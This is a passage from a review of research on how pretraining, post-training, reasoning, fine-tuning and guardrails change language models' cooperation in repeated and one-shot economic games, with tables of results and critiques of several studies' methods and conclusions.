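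This could happen because a longer record is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose that two players each defect by accident in 1 per cent of their choices. The chance that at least one defection appears in the last $L$ rounds is

$$1-0.99^{2L}$$

The chance that the record contains at least one defection is about 4 per cent for two rounds and 55 per cent for forty. A model that retaliates when the record contains a defection will therefore retaliate more often with the longer record, and each retaliation adds another defection to both players' records.

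To test whether cooperation fell because of the record's content or just its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in the five models they tested. They also paired players who saw two rounds with players who saw 80, and those with the longer record generally cooperated less. The gap was 28 points in one such pairing between two copies of Llama 4 Scout.

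Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With eighty rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 6.9 per cent when it reasoned first. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose the game that tested each model hardest, but they found smaller effects in the same direction more generally.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the stage of training at which this sensitivity appears. The table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed when the visible record grew from two rounds to forty, averaged over all the games except the traveller's dilemma:

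| Family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

Every post-trained model cooperated less with the longer record, and in six of the seven families the decline was larger than in the base model. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only seven families. The average extra decline after fine-tuning is 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 points, calculated from the paper's standard deviation. The further decline after optimisation is estimated at 2.8 points but could easily be zero.

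Post-training seems to have created the sensitivity to the record in five of the seven model families, because their base models changed by less than 2 points. Liu and colleagues describe post-training as amplifying the memory curse, but only the InternLM2 and Qwen3 base models had a clear decline to amplify, and post-training reduced it in InternLM2. A plausible explanation for the sensitivity is that supervised fine-tuning teaches models to use what is in the prompt, including a list of old defections.

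In these games, each checkpoint helped create the history it read, so the researchers also gave the fine-tuned and optimised models the same saved records from public goods games. When the prompt left open the chance of further rounds, showing the record rather than hiding it lowered contributions by 16 points in the fine-tuned models and 22 points in the optimised ones.

Showing the record also lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points when the prompt announced the final round. A player who cared only about its score would ignore the record in that round and keep the money. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may account for some of the effect.

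### One choice or two hundred rounds

The disagreement with Chan and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because they asked for single decisions. Liu and colleagues also ran one-shot versions of their games, in which preference or reward optimisation sometimes raised cooperation. In the public goods game, the optimised models contributed 8.6 points more than the fine-tuned ones in one-shot play, but 0.8 points less over 200 rounds with forty visible. In the volunteer's dilemma, the optimised models were 2.7 points ahead in one-shot play and 7.3 points behind in repeated play, and their relative position worsened in all seven model families. The shift was less consistent in the other games.

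Preference training could therefore make a model more considerate in a single choice without helping it sustain cooperation. A model that starts generously but reacts strongly to a defection may spend most of a long game defecting.

The experiment also followed one family through seven stages. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade from Alibaba's Qwen3 8B base model with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and then four more rounds of reinforcement learning. These are its cooperation rates, averaged over all the games except the traveller's dilemma:

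| Latest stage of training | One-shot | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Following explicit instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Software repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

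RLHF raised cooperation by 12 points in one-shot games but lowered it by 7 points when forty rounds were visible. The next stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. It raised cooperation with forty rounds visible by 17 points, although the task has no obvious connection to generosity. The finished model cooperated about as often as the base model when forty rounds were visible.

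The comparison of seven families used Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF checkpoint, which has the lowest forty-round cooperation rate of the model's seven stages. With the finished model, this family would have shown no overall fall in cooperation. The measured effect of post-training therefore depends on which checkpoint is used, and later stages can reverse the effects of earlier ones.

### Reading a model's choice layer by layer

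Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the point inside a model where its choice forms. They mostly studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Their paper first appeared in April 2026, and a later version revises several of its results.

This model processes a prompt in 32 layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list. After the last layer, the software converts the list at the end of the prompt into logits for the next token. A method called the logit lens does this conversion early, after each layer in turn, to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped there:

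$$z^{(l)}=W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(l)}\big),\qquad P_l(\text{Cooperate})=\frac{e^{z^{(l)}_C}}{e^{z^{(l)}_C}+e^{z^{(l)}_D}}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers after layer $l$, "norm" rescales it, and $W$ is the table of weights that turns the rescaled list into logits. $z_C$ and $z_D$ are the logits for the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

The researchers averaged the prisoner's dilemma results over 50 prompts. Each prompt contained a made-up history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected. It also included the game's name, a note that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, and an instruction to maximise the model's own points, so a model following the instructions had good reason to defect.

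Up to layer 23, counting from zero, the readings favoured defection. The probability of cooperating then rose sharply to 95 per cent at layer 30. The final layer reduced it to 39 per cent, and the margin between the two logits from about +3.0 to −0.4, so the model ended up leaning towards defection.

In the base version of Llama 3 8B, by contrast, the probability of cooperating passed 60 per cent by layer 13, peaked at about 99 per cent at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the final layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it. They suggest, as an interpretation, that the model may have learned this tendency from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing.

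They also tried to change the tuned model's choice by intervening at layer 22. They set how far the list of numbers at the end of the prompt pointed in one direction. Moving this value from one extreme to the other raised the probability of cooperating from zero to 93 per cent, and the model still wrote fluently. This is stronger evidence than the lens readings because it comes from an intervention. But when the researchers repeated the search for this direction on new prompts, they found a different one, and setting the value along it had little effect. They did not run these interventions on the base model.

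### What the layer readings leave open

The lens compares the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect", but the model may not have been about to write either word. The prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, and without any intervention the tuned model's most likely continuation began "Please respond with your answer". A 39 per cent probability of cooperating therefore means only that "Cooperate" was somewhat less likely than "Defect" at that point. The prompts also left out the chat formatting that tuned models normally receive, so the readings may not match how the model plays in an actual game.

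The comparison with the base model is less reliable than the rest because it comes from the paper's earlier version, which used a different random set of prompts. The tuned model peaked at about 80 per cent with those prompts and at 95 per cent with the new set, so the choice of prompts could partly explain the base model's higher peak. The missing correction at the end is a much larger difference and is harder to explain that way.

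The late rise also depends on the wording, since it disappeared when the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The base model may therefore strongly favour the word "Cooperate" in this kind of prompt, which is a much narrower trait than a willingness to cooperate. The same change of labels lowered cooperation from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent in three larger tuned models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

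Even with the original words, the layer readings don't reliably predict play. Llama 3 8B cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt described the same payoffs as a neutral decision task, the layer readings hardly changed, but the model cooperated in 51 per cent of rounds, with wide variation between runs.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also claim that the size of the final correction ranks three models in the same order as their behaviour when they reason first. But they seem to have misread their own scale, on which 0 means equilibrium play and 2 means constant cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3 70B had a final reading of 82 per cent for cooperation but scored 0.00 when it reasoned, so it defected almost constantly. The paper counts that score as full cooperation. The readings fit the models' direct answers better, since Llama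 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both ended above 50 per cent and always cooperated, while Llama 3 8B ended below 50 per cent and mostly defected.

### From small open models to commercial ones

The two studies give similar results for the Llama family. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B contributed 98 per cent of the time in the public goods game, compared with 30 per cent after the Allen Institute for AI's post-training. Meta's own post-training seems to have moved Llama 3 8B in the same direction. Because the two organisations trained their models separately, a quirk of one training recipe probably doesn't explain the shift. But the base models are closely related, so the results are evidence about only one model family.

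Post-training seems unlikely to be the main source of cooperation in small open models. Pretraining can give a model a strong tendency to choose the cooperative option, though this tendency may have little to do with the payoffs or may depend on a single word. Post-training seems to make many models respond more to costs and past defections, which often reduces cooperation in a long game between copies of one model.

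Large commercial models may be different. In the 2023 comparison, larger tuned models were fairer. Llama 3 70B and the two large Qwen models always cooperated in the named prisoner's dilemma when they answered directly, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected. Neither study compared a model that large with its base version, so it is unclear whether post-training failed to suppress the larger models' cooperation or helped to create it.

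Commercial models also differ in their post-training, which can include reinforcement learning on reasoning and training to play in a chosen way. The finished models in Affonso's comparison differed widely in how often they cooperated, so post-training evidently doesn't push every model towards the same rate of cooperation.

Hugging Face made Zephyr by post-training a Mistral AI base model. Zephyr contributed in 89 per cent of its public goods decisions but donated in only 15 per cent of its donation decisions, while a Mistral 7B model in Jeong's matches never defected. Because another company did Zephyr's post-training, its results can't show what Mistral AI's own post-training does. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models, so only those companies could run the same games before and after each stage of training.

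## What deliberate tuning, reasoning training and guardrails change

Outside researchers can train a finished model a little further, or change its instructions, and measure how its play changes, even though they can't repeat OpenAI's or Anthropic's post-training. If everything else stays the same, the extra training or new instructions must have caused the change. Comparing two companies' models can't show what caused a difference in play, because the models differ in too many ways.

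### Training GPT-4o to be selfish or moral

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first released in July 2025, the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make two new versions of GPT-4o. They wanted one to care only about its own points, and the other to consider also what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Let $E(x,y)$ be the average number of points that strategy $x$ earns against strategy $y$. The two goals are

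$$u_{\text{selfish}}=E(x,\hat y),\qquad u_{\text{moral}}=\tfrac12E(x,\hat y)+\tfrac12E(x,x)$$

where $\hat y$ is how the player expects others to behave. In the last term, the player imagines that it faces a copy of itself.

The moral goal does not always favour generous play. In one version of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 90 points for defecting against a cooperator, 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. Two copies of a player that always cooperates get 45 each. If the player instead defects when moving first and cooperates after a defection, one copy gets 90 and the other gets 10, an average of 50 because each copy is equally likely to move first. With the expectations about other players that the researchers used in training, the moral formula narrowly favours this second strategy.

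For each version, the researchers generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and added a worked calculation and the best answer to each. They took the expectations about other players from an earlier experiment, in which people on average expected others to cooperate 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. In about 80 per cent of the examples, other kinds of player, such as an altruist, would have chosen differently.

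The new versions then played the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and the ultimatum game, with six sets of payoffs for each game and 50 runs of each set. In this trust game, the second player either returns a share of the money or keeps it all.

| GPT-4o's choice | Untuned | Tuned to be selfish | Tuned to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
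| Cooperates after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Training GPT-4o on four hundred examples was enough to change its response to a cooperative partner from almost constant cooperation to constant defection. This is strong evidence that training can give a model a particular way of playing.

It is less clear that the selfish version learned to calculate. With the expectations used in training, cooperating first is better in only one of the six sets of payoffs, but the selfish version cooperated first every time. The researchers suggest that their selection of examples caused this, because a selfish player should cooperate first in many of the examples they kept. The model may therefore have learned to answer "cooperate first, then defect" whatever the payoffs.

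There is more evidence that the moral version learned its formula. With the 90, 45, 15 and 10 payoffs, it responded to cooperation by cooperating only 32 per cent of the time. A variant without identity cues, which tell the model what kind of agent it is, defected first and cooperated after a defection in every run, matching the formula exactly. With these payoffs, removing the cues lowered first-mover cooperation from 90 per cent to zero. It also lowered the share of trust games in which the selfish version returned money, from 55 to 9 per cent. The researchers nonetheless describe the effect of the cues as limited.

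### How far the new preferences carried over

The selfish version should never return money in the trust game, so its 55 per cent is only a partial success. The results were worse in the ultimatum game. Accepting an unequal split earns at least 15 points and rejecting it earns 10, so accepting is always the better choice under both formulas. Untuned GPT-4o accepted the worst offer, an 85–15 split, in 54 per cent of runs. After tuning, the selfish version never accepted it, which lost it five points each time, and the moral version accepted it in 2 per cent of runs.

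The researchers also fitted all of these choices with a broader formula that included dislike of inequality and the moral term. The estimated weight on the moral term was 0.05 for untuned GPT-4o and 0.41 for the moral version, close to the 0.5 used in its training. The selfish version should have had a weight of zero, but its estimate rose to 0.17.

A pricing game took the models further from their training examples. Two copies sold competing products for 300 rounds, with three runs for each prompt. The Nash equilibrium price was 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both sellers would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit and the other encouraged sellers to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival sells more units. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds:

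| Version of GPT-4o | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

This experiment offers a rare comparison of the effects of training and wording. Wording had the larger effect. Changing the prompt lowered the untuned model's price by 0.31, while fine-tuning lowered it by at most 0.20 with the prompt held fixed. Fine-tuning also made the models less sensitive to wording, since the moral version's price differed by only 0.20 between the two prompts.

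The researchers consider the moral version's low prices consistent with its moral preferences, but the formula for those preferences implies that it should charge more than the selfish version. If both sellers raise their price above 1.47 together, both earn more, and a player who imagines facing a copy of itself gives weight to that outcome. Lower prices help customers, but the formula does not include customers. The fine-tuning changed how GPT-4o set prices, but apparently not by giving it the preference the researchers intended.

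The last test was about driverless cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. The selfish version's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 out of 100 when the imagined fellow passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a relative. The researchers read this as self-interest, but the model would be a passenger in both cases, and its training formula assigns no value to relatives.

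Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used rewards instead of worked examples in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). According to *MoralReason* (2025), they trained models in strategic games with several reward schemes, including a utilitarian one based on a move's consequences for everyone and a deontological one based on whether the move obeyed a moral rule. The models applied what they had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* treats this as weak evidence of a general moral preference, because the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training games. The GPT-4o experiment used tests that were less like the training, and its models changed their behaviour but often departed from the formulas.

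### Reasoning with and without reasoning training

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. Such a model may play differently from an ordinary model because of the reasoning it writes or because the extra training changed its weights. Researchers can separate these two causes by prompting an ordinary model to reason, which does not change its weights.

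Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning in a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players could keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which was doubled and split equally among all four. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 runs when it answered directly and in 33 of 100 when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. The weights stayed the same, so the reasoning must have caused the drop. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer also lowered contributions sharply. The prompt never told it to maximise its points, but one chain of reasoning included a step to ensure its own self-interest.

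Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies, with 100 runs per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who would receive double.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| OpenAI o1 | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
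| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the gap varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most useful case because extended thinking is a setting users can switch on, so both rows describe the same model. Its cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points with extended thinking on. Reasoning evidently doesn't make every model selfish, and its effect depends on the model.

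Each of the other pairs consists of two different models, which Li and Shirado assume had similar underlying training. GPT-4o cooperated much less when it reasoned, so reasoning plausibly explains much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, but o1's weights differ too. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with, although it gave away half of its points in the dictator game.

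The option labels may exaggerate Gemini's fall in cooperation. Option A always meant cooperating in these two games, and in two others it meant paying to punish someone for behaving badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96 per cent of the time in all four, so it may just have favoured the first option. In the dictator game, which has no labelled options, Gemini still gave away 17 points fewer with reasoning, a smaller but real difference.

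The fall in cooperation also reduced group earnings in repeated play. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but GPT-4o's contributions declined, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

### A longer game with rewards and punishments

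Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would spend tokens to keep a group cooperating. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each player joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied a group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its members. With all seven players in one group, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. In one of the two groups, members could also spend a token to add one token to another player's score or remove three.

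| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. The ordinary models also kept their groups together mostly with rewards, while people in the original human experiment relied more on punishment. But the three o3-mini rows show that model contributing more as its reasoning setting rises. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once, and its average combines players who contributed heavily with players who gave little, so the rise may be due to chance. It still counts against the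 idea that each additional step of reasoning makes a model less cooperative.

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest contributor here, was not generally cooperative either. It cooperated in only a fifth of its decisions in Affonso's games, and in *The Memory Curse* it went from full cooperation to almost none when it reasoned first.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* also tested two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on the same sequential-game prompts as GPT-4o. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in 2 per cent of cases or fewer on average. They almost never returned money in the trust game, and they accepted every unequal split. Without any special tuning, they followed the selfish formula much more closely than the version of GPT-4o trained on it. Because they are separate models from GPT-4o, this comparison can't show whether reasoning training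 caused the difference. But their consistent calculation seems more likely to come from training on hard technical problems than from a taste for selfishness, especially as careful calculation leads to accepting a low offer.

Li and Shirado instead suggest that human feedback teaches models to give spontaneously, and that reasoning methods may have inherited a competitive approach from earlier programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They present this as a possibility for further research and did not test either part. Comparisons of training stages in small open models don't support the first part, and for the second, it is unclear how the history of a technique would affect a model's choices.

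### Recent models and games that reward cooperation

Newer models may no longer show the gap. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. In one-shot play, all six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning, so there was no cooperation for reasoning to reduce. This fits the results of Kundu and colleagues, in which eight of nine models, all except GPT-4o, nearly always defected against an unspecified partner.

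Different instructions may explain part of the contrast with the 2025 experiments. Tewolde and colleagues describe their players as having selfish goals, while Li and Shirado set no goal. Defecting in a one-shot dilemma is the right choice for a player told to score as many points as possible. To test fairly whether ordinary models have become less generous, researchers would need to use the old prompts with the new models.

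The same models cooperated much more when the researchers changed the game so that cooperating could earn a player more. In one version, players could sign contracts with payments between them. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator $t$ points, cooperating is better against a cooperator when $2>3-t$ and against a defector when $t>1$. Both conditions hold for any payment above 1 point, so a selfish player should cooperate whatever the other does.

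Contracts worked well, as did mediators, trusted third parties that choose moves for the players who delegate to them. Repeating the game was much less reliable when players met different partners. The models justified most of their decisions, including many cooperative ones, by self-interest. A model that defects in one-shot games may therefore be a good partner, without retraining, under rules that reward cooperation.

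### How refusals and filters could change a result

Guardrails could affect strategic choices by several routes, and some of them don't touch the model's preferences at all. A refusal or an outside filter can remove an answer from the data. Suppose a model would cooperate with probability $p$, and that guardrails remove a share $r_C$ of its cooperative answers and $r_D$ of its defections. If the researcher discards the missing answers, or asks again until the model gives a usable one, the measured cooperation rate is

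$$\frac{p(1-r_C)}{p(1-r_C)+(1-p)(1-r_D)}$$

If a model cooperates half the time and guardrails remove 40 per cent of its defections but none of its cooperative answers, 62.5 per cent of the remaining answers will be cooperative. This could happen if a story described defection as cheating or harming someone. It is unlikely when the answer is a single neutral letter, so refusals and filters are a poor explanation for gaps in results in games with options called J and F.

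In the driverless-car test, the models often declined to answer until the researchers added a system prompt explaining that the scenarios were hypothetical and part of a study. These refusals are a measured effect of safety training on whether a model takes part, but they don't show whether it changes the model's choices. GPT-4o also favoured other people over itself in these dilemmas, and the researchers suggest that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may be responsible. This is a guess, because they had no version of GPT-4o without such training to compare.

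Refusal training could also affect moves more directly, because it changes the same weights that produce them. There is some evidence that training on games changes how a model refuses. After fine-tuning on the game examples, GPT-4o was much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, and less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Training on refusals could plausibly change how a model plays, but this experiment did not test that.

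An outside filter, by contrast, does not change the model's weights or logits. It can affect a game only by blocking a message, replacing it or making the program ask the model again. Researchers can detect this quite easily by recording each answer before and after the filter.

### Standing instructions and written principles

Standing instructions are easier to test, because an experimenter can change the system prompt alone. When the researchers in the fine-tuning experiment gave untuned GPT-4o a system prompt describing it as purely self-interested, its first-mover cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma fell from 97 to 66 per cent. But it still did not play selfishly. It cooperated almost every time after its partner cooperated, when a selfish player would defect, and its cooperation after its partner defected rose from 2 to 34 per cent.

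By contrast, GPT-4o almost always defected when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. Naming a concrete goal may work better than describing a character, although the two experiments also used different games.

Describing GPT-4o as moral hardly changed its play in the prisoner's dilemma, where it already cooperated, but in the ultimatum game it cut the model's acceptance of an 80–20 split from 96 to 4 per cent. The researchers conclude that such prompts change surface behaviour without teaching the model the underlying logic of a preference. That may be right, but a change this large still matters to anyone negotiating with the model.

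Standing instructions alone can't explain the gaps that Li and Shirado found, because the researchers gave all eight models the same short system prompt, which asked them only to read the instructions carefully and answer. Standing instructions could contribute to differences between consumer chat products, where each company can add its own.

Published principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitutional AI, affect a game only when someone puts them into the prompt or uses them in training. Putting moral language in the prompt has had mixed results. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave models an explicit moral context in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. The models often failed to act on it, particularly when doing so meant earning fewer points.

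Training on principles, as in constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, may have a more lasting effect. Deliberative alignment trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. Affonso suggests that constitutional AI makes Anthropic's models resemble one another, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Changing one guardrail at a time

A proper test would change a single guardrail and keep the weights and prompts the same. For standing instructions and outside filters, researchers could run the same model with and without them. Refusal training takes more work to test because it produces new weights. Researchers could give two copies of one open checkpoint the same further training, except that one copy would learn from refusal examples and the other from the same number of ordinary answers. The second copy needs this training because any extra training might alter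 a model's play, as 400 worked examples did with GPT-4o. To test a written principle, researchers could train two copies on the same principles but reword one principle for the second copy, for example to put more weight on fairness.

Both copies should then play the same games with the same paraphrases, and the researchers should count refusals separately from moves. With 40 paraphrases, ten runs of each and the variances from the earlier three-paraphrase example, the standard error of the difference between the two copies would be about 3 percentage points if both reacted to the paraphrases in the same way, and about 8 points if their reactions were unrelated. This test would be precise enough to detect an effect as large as that of reasoning on GPT-4o, but not one as small as that of extended thinking on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

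Two copies can also differ by chance, since training usually involves random choices such as the order of the examples. The researchers should therefore train several copies with the guardrail and several without it, and check that the difference between the two groups is larger than the differences within them.
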